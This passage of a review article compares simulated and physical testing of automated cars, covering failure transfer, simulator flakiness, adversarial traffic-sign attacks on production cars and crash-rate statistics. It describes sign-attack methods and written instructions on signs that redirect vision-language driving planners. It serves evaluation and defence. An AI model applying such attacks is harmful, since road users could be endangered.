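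They then repeated seven cases on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three had been safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases (M1 to M3), and two had been safe with only safe cases around them (S1 and S2). The table gives the smallest distance between the two centres, in metres.

| Case | In simulation | On the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
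| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | **1.94**, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe (93.3%). The exception was a near miss in M3, where the distance shrank to 1.94 m, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

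### What 23 runs can establish

Both percentages are very uncertain. If k of n runs are unsafe, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the failure rate p that solves

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^{\,i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.025 .$$

If k runs are unsafe, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate at which k or more unsafe runs would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For five unsafe runs out of eight, the interval is 24% to 91%. For 14 safe runs out of 15, the interval for the rate of safe runs is 68% to 99.8%.

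Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if repeated runs of one case were independent. If all 23 runs were independent and simulation had no predictive value, the unsafe runs would be this concentrated in F1 and F2 only 0.9% of the time. The evidence is weaker when counting cases instead of runs. Three of the seven cases had at least one unsafe run, including both F1 and F2, and three cases chosen at random would include both 14% of the time.

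The results also depend on the definition of "unsafe". The 2.5 m limit is measured from the car's centre, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but only 0.95 m from the side, so a pedestrian can be "unsafe" while standing a metre and a half from the door. One F2 run missed the limit by only 6 cm. In S1, supposedly one of the safest cases, the car came within 2.79 m. With a limit of 3 m, the number of safe runs outside the F cases would fall from 14 to 13 of 15.

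The 93.3% is also weak evidence of how many dangerous crossings the simulator missed. About 1,268 of the simulated crossings were safe. If one in 15 of these were unsafe on the track, that would be about 85 dangerous crossings, compared with 16 among the 26 that simulation had identified. The real number is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose three of the five safe cases from near the failures. But the two safest cases had only five runs in total. The search therefore found dangerous crossings but did not show that the rest were safe. Estimating a crash rate from paired tests takes further statistical work.

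### Staging errors and simulator errors

Track testing was slow. Eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and calibrating the equipment, and the runs took another half day, at 10 to 15 minutes each. If all eight stayed for both halves, the testing took 64 person-hours, or nearly three per run.

The track tests were also staged imprecisely. The platform that pulled the dummy could not start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Satellite positioning errors could have shifted the car's starting point. The track and simulation results may therefore differ partly because the track tests ran slightly different cases.

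To reduce this problem, Fremont and colleagues used the actual timings from four recorded track runs to simulate each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in position or time and treats one second as equal to one metre. The distance was 5.1 to 10.9 between track and simulation, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 among the five identical simulations. Even with corrected timings, the simulated car did not follow the real one closely. It turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly.

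The researchers simulated four runs again, but not the near miss in M3. They also don't report how many of the repeated simulations were unsafe, which would have been the most useful comparison for a safety test.

Judging by the software's records, the six unsafe runs had three likely causes. In four runs, Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and passing her. In one, it wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. In the other, which ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Planning errors such as alternating between yielding and passing can occur in a simulator even if its images are poor, which may be one reason F1 and F2 were dangerous in both settings.

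Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019 and was the newest version that the car's computer could run. It is now nearly eight years old, so its failure rates are not evidence of how current driving software performs. The method of searching for failures in simulation and repeating selected cases on a track is still useful.

### One model car in four kinds of test

Fremont and colleagues could list possible causes of the reality gap but not separate them. In their model-car experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues did this by replacing simulated parts with real ones:

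- **All simulated:** the car, its sensors and its surroundings exist only in software.
- **Real car, simulated sensors:** the car drives across a real floor while cameras around the room track its position. The simulator generates what its sensors would see from there.
- **Mixed reality:** the car uses its real camera and depth sensor, and software inserts virtual objects into their data. In a depth image, it keeps the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel.
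- **All real:** the car, its sensors and the obstacles are physical.

The tests covered a network that steers directly from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with the depth sensor. In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections after turns. In the hard scenario, one obstacle stood on a turn and the other just after it. A third scenario used another room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane.

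| System and scenario | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

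The easy scenario cannot distinguish the four methods because no failures occurred in it. The other results for the network show that one simulator can be wrong in both directions about the same driving system, with false alarms in the hard scenario and missed failures in the new room.

Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, but with so few runs, some of that agreement could be luck. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%, so the modular system's results do not show that mixed reality was more accurate than simulated sensors on a real car. The network's results in the hard scenario are much clearer, with five failures in five runs against none.

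### Perception and actuation

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that errors in perception contributed more to the behaviour gap than errors in actuation. In the hard scenario, the network failed with simulated images whether the car was real or simulated, and succeeded with images from the real camera. When the researchers bypassed the modular system's perception and gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car's failures fell from four in eight runs to none.

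On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 m too small, compared with a real radius of 1.79 m. Yet once both cars had exact obstacle positions, their paths differed by only 0.25 m on the researchers' measure, down from 1.37 m. This is probably because a controller that keeps measuring the car's position can correct a turn that is too tight, but can't avoid an obstacle that perception has missed. At higher speeds, the controller would have less time to make corrections, and steering and braking errors could matter more.

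The size of the actuation gap is also unclear. In the straight-line tests, the simulated car reportedly covered 30% more distance than the real one in the same three seconds, but at a 70% lower average speed, which is impossible. The near-perfect results for a real car with simulated sensors also show little, because that test uses the real car.

Training also favored real images, because the network was trained only on 50 laps driven with the real camera. A network trained on both real and simulated images might have handled the simulated obstacles well. The experiment shows that unfamiliar images can invalidate a simulated test, but it does not show that perception is always the larger problem.

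Mixed reality keeps most of the image real, but an inserted obstacle is still a computer graphic. Mixed-reality tests can therefore show whether a car reacts in time to an obstacle it detects, but they give weaker evidence on whether it would detect the real object. Placement errors also grow with distance. For a single obstacle, the virtual and real outlines overlapped by 0.90 at 1.2 m and 0.68 at 1.6 m, where 1 is a perfect match. With two obstacles at 1.6 m, the overlap was 0.29.

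Mixed reality is fairly common in research despite these limits. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and counted 21 that use it to reduce the reality gap. The model-car study suggests searching for failures in simulation and repeating them in mixed reality before any fully physical test.

### Attacked images on a simulated and a real model car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared adversarial attacks in simulation and in the real world. The study used a 1:16 scale car that followed the centre of an 11 m indoor track, and a digital copy of the car and track. Three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered from camera images.

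This attack calculates one pattern in advance, from the network and its training images, and adds it to every camera image to push the steering left or right. FGSM and PGD, by contrast, calculate a new perturbation for every input. The researchers tested each network in each world against 12 versions of the attack, varying its strength, its direction, and whether they applied it throughout the lap or only near a curve. The table gives the number of laps in which the car left the track, even briefly.

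| Network | Simulated car | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Total | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

No version of the attack had a more severe result on the real car than in simulation, so all 22 physical failures must also have occurred in simulation. This means that 69% of the simulated failures recurred physically.

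Ordinary image faults had the opposite tendency, causing more failures in real laps than in simulated ones. Stocco and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. The car left the track without recovering in 191 of 285 real laps and 152 of 285 simulated ones. The next table compares these results with the track test of the hesitating pedestrian.

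| Physical test | Physical failures where simulation failed | Physical failures where simulation passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size car, hesitating pedestrian | 5 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Model car, attacked images | 22 of 32 | 0 of 4 |
| Model car, corrupted images | About 180 of 197 | 25 of 86 |

The counts in the last row combine two of the paper's tables, which differ by two laps on how often the simulated car passed. Either way, simulation gave far more false confidence about corrupted images than about attacks.

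Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the attack, while the clean images of a simulator are easier to manipulate. This is plausible, but the simulated and real cars also ran differently trained networks. The researchers trained one version of each network on simulated laps and another on real laps, and calculated a separate attack pattern for each. The outcome of the attack therefore transferred, but nobody tested whether a pattern made for the simulated car would work on the real one. Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten failures that did not recur, and its real-world version may have turned out more robust. Training several versions in each world would have helped to settle this.

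One attack method and three networks on one track are too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that developers can reliably test attacks of this kind in simulation alone. The software also added the pattern directly to the real car's camera images, so the pattern did not have to work after printing, at a distance or in changing light, as an attack on a traffic sign must.

The networks' uncertainty helped identify which simulated tests to repeat on the real car. The researchers measured it by randomly switching off some of the networks' units during driving and calculating the spread of the resulting steering angles. Of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation, they selected the 42 with the highest uncertainty, which included 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car. The paper puts the time saved at about 13 hours, but the 44 skipped tests would have taken less than four hours at the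 stated five minutes each. The uncertainty cut-off also came from the same laps it was tested on, so it may work less well on new ones.

### Simulators that give different results on repeated runs

Stocco and colleagues ran each version of an attack or corruption once in simulation and once in the real world. A single run is not enough if the same test can give different results, as often happens in simulators. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed.

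*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between runs with the same starting conditions and events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel computing as possible causes. For example, if two processes run in parallel, a camera image may reach the driving software just before a control step in one run and just after it in the next.

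Estimates of how often this changes a result vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was 1 to 5%, depending on the definition of failure, and the researchers discarded those tests. Discarding them gives cleaner data but may remove the cases in which a small difference decides whether the car passes or fails.

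Differences between repeated simulations can also come from the driving software. Fremont and colleagues describe LGSVL as deterministic and attribute the differences between their identical simulations to Apollo or its connection to the simulator. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which also tested Apollo in LGSVL, could not fully reproduce many of the failures it found and names Apollo as a main reason.

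Flaky tests make the reality gap look larger than it is. Suppose a case fails with probability p in simulation and q on the track. One simulation and one track run then agree with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

Even if the simulator is perfect, the two results agree only 53% of the time when both probabilities are 0.625. The near miss in M3 therefore does not prove a simulator error. The same case might also have been unsafe in some simulations if the researchers had repeated it often enough.

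A search for failures adds a selection effect. Suppose 20 cases fail 70% of the time and another 1,200 fail 1% of the time. If each case runs once, the search will find about 14 failures from the first group and 12 from the second. If those 26 cases run again in the same simulator, only about ten will fail. If only ten failed on the track, that would look like poor transfer, even without a reality gap. Fremont and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing F1 and F2 from a cluster of unsafe cases, since an isolated failure is more likely to be a fluke. Repeating each selected case several times in simulation before the track test would reduce it further.

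*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same tests in different simulators and prioritizes tests whose outcomes match, on the assumption that these are less likely to be flaky. This can filter out the faults of a single simulator, but two simulators can share a mistake, such as overestimating tyre grip. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their mapping study that no one has shown that agreement between simulators implies agreement with physical tests.

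Making a simulator fully deterministic would help engineers reproduce a bug but would not make the simulation more realistic. On the track, the smallest distance in M2 ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m, and a simulation that gives 4.78 m every time does not show this variation.

### From a model car to a full-size one

A model car has real motors, tyres and camera noise, but it is not a full-size car in miniature. Its braking and its delays scale differently. Take a model n times smaller than the full-size car, with length ℓ, speed v, braking deceleration a and reaction delay τ. Measured in car lengths, it travels

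$$\frac{v^2}{2a\ell}\ \text{while braking}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{v\tau}{\ell}\ \text{during the delay}.$$

If a full-size car and a 1:n model have the same deceleration and delay, the full-size car must drive √n times as fast as the model to have the same braking distance relative to its size, but n times as fast to travel the same relative distance during the delay. The 1:16 car drove at up to 1.4 m/s, which corresponds to a full-size speed of 20 km/h for braking and 81 km/h for delay. To match both at 20 km/h, the model's delay would have to be a quarter of the full-size car's. A late camera image can therefore be much more serious for the model than for a full-size car with a comparable relative braking distance.

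Other parts of the model-car tests were easier than real driving. In the experiment with four kinds of test, the tracking cameras located the car to within a millimetre, and a desktop computer ran the driving software. The model's "lidar" was a small depth sensor with a range of 5 m, so it avoided the errors that a rotating lidar causes with fast traffic. Neither study had other moving road users. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a small car may not reproduce the effects of suspension and weight distribution.

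Replacing one component at a time should also help find the causes of a reality gap with larger cars. However, the larger cars' failure rates and the relative importance of perception and actuation may differ from those of the model cars.

According to the mapping study, 76 of the 235 studies used a full-size vehicle and nine used a small one, but only one investigated whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

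The same mapping study includes two recent studies with full-size vehicles. In 2025, Ganesan and colleagues compared Autoware's motion planning in simulation and in a real electric car, using measures such as speed, steering and path error. In 2026, Arango and colleagues presented a platform for developing and validating driving software, with results that include pass or disengagement rates. Neither kind of measure alone is enough to show how often simulated failures recur in reality. The mapping study calls for paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality. No full-size study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for failures found by an adversarial search, with current driving software and repeated runs in both settings.

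## Traffic-sign attacks from the laboratory to production cars

An attacker can alter a traffic sign without access to the car, but needs access to change its camera images in software, rewrite the state vector or delay sensor data. A hiding attack makes the car's software miss a real sign, an appearing attack makes it recognize a sign that isn't there, and a misclassification attack makes it mistake one sign for another. Researchers have tested these attacks in four settings and defined success differently in each.

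| Setting | The attack succeeds if | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Image dataset | The network mislabels a picture of a sign | The approach to the sign, tracking and braking |
| Rendered images from a simulator | The network misreads an artificial scene | Real print, light and cameras, and usually the driving |
| Whole driving system | The car runs a stop sign, or stops for a false one | Any tracker, speed or brake setting not tried |
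| Car on sale | The dashboard omits a real sign or shows a false one | Whether the car would have braked |

### Sign photographs and rendered billboards

Two common datasets are GTSRB, with German signs, and LISA, with American ones. The classifiers in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) labelled 98.8% and 99.6% of unaltered signs correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier labelled the sign as the specific wrong one the attacker wanted. Getting a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign was hardest, probably because the two look so different.

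Printed signs are a harder test, but their size affects what the results mean. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), attacks on photographed prints worked less well as the camera moved away. The prints were on A4 paper, and a sign 20 cm wide at 5 m looks as large as a 75 cm sign at almost 19 m, so the distances in such a test are not equivalent to distances on a road.

A simulator can produce matched images that road recordings cannot. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues) presents a tool that places a pattern on a billboard or the back of a truck in the CARLA simulator and captures images of it from many positions. The tool adds exact labels for four tasks: dividing an image into classes such as road and cars, detecting objects in two dimensions, detecting them in three dimensions, and estimating distance. For each of ten situations, the researchers made test sets of 50 images with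 an adversarial pattern, with a random pattern and with no pattern. The images are otherwise identical, so any difference in the network's output comes from the pattern.

The datasets contain no altered signs. The researchers suggest that billboards could stand in for them, but the billboard pattern measures 3.7 by 7.4 m, about 60 times the area of a 75 cm stop sign. The images are separate stills, so a missed object has no effect on a car's driving. The scores can also mislead, since average precision for object detection hardly changed under attack even though Nesti and colleagues could see the effect in the images.

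### From missed frames to a missed stop

A car approaching a stop sign takes dozens of pictures of it and does not have to detect it in every one, because its tracker keeps a detected object in memory until a set number of consecutive misses. Suppose an attack hides the sign in half the frames, at random. If the tracker drops an object after six misses, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If the tracker drops an object only after 40 misses, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has a 1.5% chance of hiding it in any given 40 consecutive frames. At 20 frames a second and 35 mph (56 km/h), the car travels 31 m during those 40 frames.

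To make a car run a stop sign, an attack has to hide the sign almost continuously from the limit of the detector's normal range down to the car's braking distance. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. With gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², it needs about 18, 26 and 36 m. Hiding the sign only within the braking distance is usually too late, because the car is already stopping, and hiding it beyond the detector's normal range has no effect.

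Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much this protects a car. They printed full-size stop signs with three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 m to 4 m. They calculated how often four object detectors found the signs in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car received detections at these rates, and its tracker, planner and controller determined whether it stopped.

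In the five combinations of attack and detector, the detectors missed the sign in 5 to 71% of frames. Yet the car never ran the sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, for example, the car needs 15 m to stop, and the YOLO v3 detector still found the SIB sign in 90% of frames taken between 15 and 20 m from the sign.

The 71% figure greatly overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, but the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66%. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

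Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take braking distance into account. The table compares the original and redesigned versions.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Stop signs run, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Stop signs run, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71% | 0% at 25 mph | 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 70% | 40% and 100% |
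| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 62% | 10%, 80% and 100% |

The redesigned attacks caused violations in about 70% of runs, so tracking and braking distance do not protect a car from every attack. The table leaves out speeds at which the car ran an unaltered sign. This exclusion is sensible, but it conflicts with the paper's first set of results, which lists no violations without an attack at any of the three speeds.

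The original attacks' failure also depended on the car's settings. With gentle braking at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. But braking that gently meant starting 36 m away, where YOLO v5 detected even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames, so some of these violations may be due to a weak detector rather than the attack. The simulation also removed detections independently in each frame. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which would make a tracker more likely to lose the sign.

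### Newer tests of complete stops

The detectors in that study are now old, but a later simulation also found missed stops. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the redesigned type of attack in CARLA at 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to stop once it detected the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. *AdROD* distinguished safe stops before the line, marginal stops on or just beyond it, and missed stops.

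Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed. Under attack, its performance fell quickly as speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than half its stops, even with a weaker pattern that was closer to the surrounding brightness. A defence that keeps randomly varying the detector prevented every missed stop up to 35 km/h.

The printed version may be less dangerous than the simulated one. In an outdoor test, the pattern had no effect on the undefended detector between 20 and 12 m from the sign. A car at 40 km/h covers those 8 m in 0.7 seconds, or 14 frames at the simulator's rate. That is more than enough for three detections, so the car should have started braking before the attack took effect. Differences in camera and image size could also explain the discrepancy.

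In *RACF* (2026), a physical vehicle drove up to stop signs in ten trials per condition, with two stops in each. The attack worked mainly when it covered 90 to 100% of the sign, which would also hide the sign from people. It began only after the vehicle had reliably detected the sign, so a system that stores detected signs would already have recorded this one.

Overall driving scores can make a missed stop look minor. The CARLA score in *AD²* is multiplied by 0.8 for each stop sign the car runs, so a car that finishes its route and runs one sign still gets 80 out of 100.

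### Four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign-recognition system. Later tests each covered only one production car model, until the group behind the 2023 simulation tested four. That group, Wang, Xie and colleagues, described the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented them at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

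The cars were from model years 2023 and 2024. One recognized only stop signs, one recognized both stop signs and speed limits, and two recognized only speed limits. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers developed the attacks against two publicly available detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars. They used three attacks, two detectors and five pairs of car and sign, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. They drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 m from the sign. A hiding attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

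| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars recognized every unaltered sign. Two attacks succeeded, both hiding the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attack with the highest published success rate never worked, while the one with the lowest did, so the published rates did not predict which attack would fool a production car.

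Some of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from differences in the attacks and the measurements rather than from the cars. Wang and colleagues had to recreate the attacks because the original code was not public. On six other academic detectors, their versions hid the stop sign in 39% of frames on average, and their version of FTE hid it in only 36%. The published figures also average results over frames or distances, while the new one counts whole approaches.

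The researchers ran each combination only three times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 71%. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Cars that remember signs

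Wang and colleagues propose that part of the explanation is a memory for signs, which they call spatial memorization. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

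This makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Divide the approach into m periods, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and let f be the attack's chance of success in period i. If the periods are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i).$$

With five periods and a 50% chance of success in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. When the formula is applied to the recreated attacks on the six academic detectors, the average success rate for hiding falls from 39% to 12.6%.

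That is fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars, but the calculation assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph. At 5 mph, the car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with 3.2 seconds at 35 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it hides the sign for the whole approach 71% of the time at 35 mph but 9% at 5 mph. The slow test may therefore make production cars look safer from hiding attacks than they are in traffic.

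The independence assumption is doubtful too. Each of the 30 combinations either succeeded all three times or failed all three times. If the outcome in each second were independent of the others, some mixed results would be likely. The pattern suggests that particular attacks exploit lasting weaknesses in particular cars.

Memory also cannot explain which car was vulnerable, because the car that the attacks fooled had it and the only car without it resisted every attack. The scoring may have hidden some of the memory's effect, since a hiding attack apparently counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it. Different detectors or thresholds for reporting a sign could explain the results equally well.

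The memory makes the driver less likely to miss a real sign. If the car recognizes a stop sign from a distance and a lorry or a sticker then hides it, the warning remains. The warning also remains for a false sign, even if the car recognized it for only a second. For misclassification attacks, the result depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one, which the researchers did not test.

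### False signs on the dashboard

Appearing attacks have since worked much better on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or street art. The patterns made one production car display a 5 km/h speed limit and another display a warning of children crossing, and the overall success rate was 97%. The researchers drove away after every run to clear the cars' memory. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the pattern for a real sign.

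The 97% is based on what an observer in the back seat saw on the display, so it doesn't show whether the cars braked. The evidence for braking comes from a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop needlessly in all ten runs. Earlier attacks that made false signs appear never made the simulated car stop, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the attacks' short range. A car that stores recognized signs might react differently, since even a late, brief recognition could put a false speed limit on its display.

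### Joining a simulator to a physical car

A mixed test could connect the display in a real car with the braking in a simulated one. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links CARLA to physical vehicles, including laboratory robots and cars from Tesla, Xiaomi and Xpeng. It offers 23 digital attacks on sensor data and 10 physical attacks on the appearance of objects. Engineers can develop an attack in simulation, repeat it with real hardware and then try it with a physical car. The platform can also record a driver's brain activity, eye movements and takeovers.

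*MetAdv* is a three-page demonstration paper and reports no success rates, so it does not show that simulated attacks transfer to these cars. It proposes judging robustness by how often drivers take over, but that rate also depends on the driver. A cautious driver may brake before the car can react to the sign, and a trusting one may not notice that the car has missed it. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) also combines virtual traffic with a physical car, but its adversarial tests make other vehicles more aggressive and do not alter the signs.

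### Planners that read text

Planners built on vision-language models can process text, so an attacker may not need a specially calculated pattern. In *CHAI* (2025), written instructions on signs changed the driving model DriveLM's output action. The instructions worked in Chinese and Spanish, and the mixed English-Spanish phrase "Turn izquierda" produced a left turn.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows a model making two opposite errors on edited street images. In one scene, the model was told to drive ahead but followed the text on a billboard and turned right. In another, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. Ignoring all text would correct the first error but guarantee the second. The paper's defence, which first judges whether text is relevant, handled both cases correctly.

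These tests usually count an attack as successful if the model writes the wrong answer. *PhysPatch* (2025) has a language model rate how closely a planner's text matches the idea of a vehicle stopping for a stop sign. A text that mentions a stop sign in a traffic setting can score 0.7 to 0.9 out of 1, even if it doesn't say the car stopped.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop results for other kinds of attack. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases against the planner Alpamayo 1 and 48% against its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks on the meaning of the planners' written reasoning succeeded in 48 to 62% of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44% against Alpamayo 1.5. These figures do not show how either planner would respond to an altered sign. No study from 2026 appears to have tested a printed sign against a vision-language planner in control of a full-size car.

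## Estimating crash rates from few real miles and many simulated ones

A missed stop sign or a failed turn shows that a car can fail, but not how often. Comparing an automated car with human drivers requires a rate, such as deaths per mile, and deaths are so rare that measuring this rate on the road takes an enormous number of miles. Two statistical methods can reduce that number. Importance sampling tests the car mainly in dangerous traffic, then adjusts the measured crash rate for how rare such traffic is. Control variates combine a few real runs with many simulated ones.

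### Why road testing alone takes too long

In 2013, 1.09 people died in American traffic for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no more dangerous than this. If p is the probability of a death in any one mile, a fleet completes n miles without a death with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5% for a fleet with the human death rate:

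$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}=\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require data on 96 deaths caused by the fleet, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years of driving.

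Less serious events are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a fleet crashes less often. But a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low death rate.

The 400-year estimate also depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. A fleet that large could work for monitoring cars already in use, but using it as a test before release would put 100,000 unproven cars on the road.

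### Importance sampling with two outcomes

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one test in 10,000 and drives normally in the rest. The tested car hits it in 20% of the hard-braking tests and in none of the others. The crash rate is then 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 tests.

Engineers can instead make the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of the tests. Hard braking is now 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as only 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. In 1,000 tests, they can expect 500 cases of hard braking and 100 crashes, which gives

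$$\frac{100\times0.0002}{1000}=0.00002,$$

the correct rate. Estimating it to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 1.5 million tests in natural traffic, but only about 270 with the added braking.

In the general formula, x is everything the surrounding traffic does during a test, P(x) is its probability in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test:

$$\hat P_{\text{crash}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

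I is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if q(x) is above zero for every x that can occur in natural traffic and lead to a crash.

The method does not work for deliberate attacks, such as altered stop signs or PGD perturbations. Their frequency depends on attackers' choices, so there is no natural frequency to use as P(x). Tests of these attacks can show how much damage is possible, but not a crash rate per mile.

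### The Michigan experiment

In real traffic, danger can come from any of several vehicles at any moment, so choosing a good q is difficult. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. They started from a traffic model based on recordings of ordinary driving. Every tenth of a second, a simulated vehicle either changes lanes or takes one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s².

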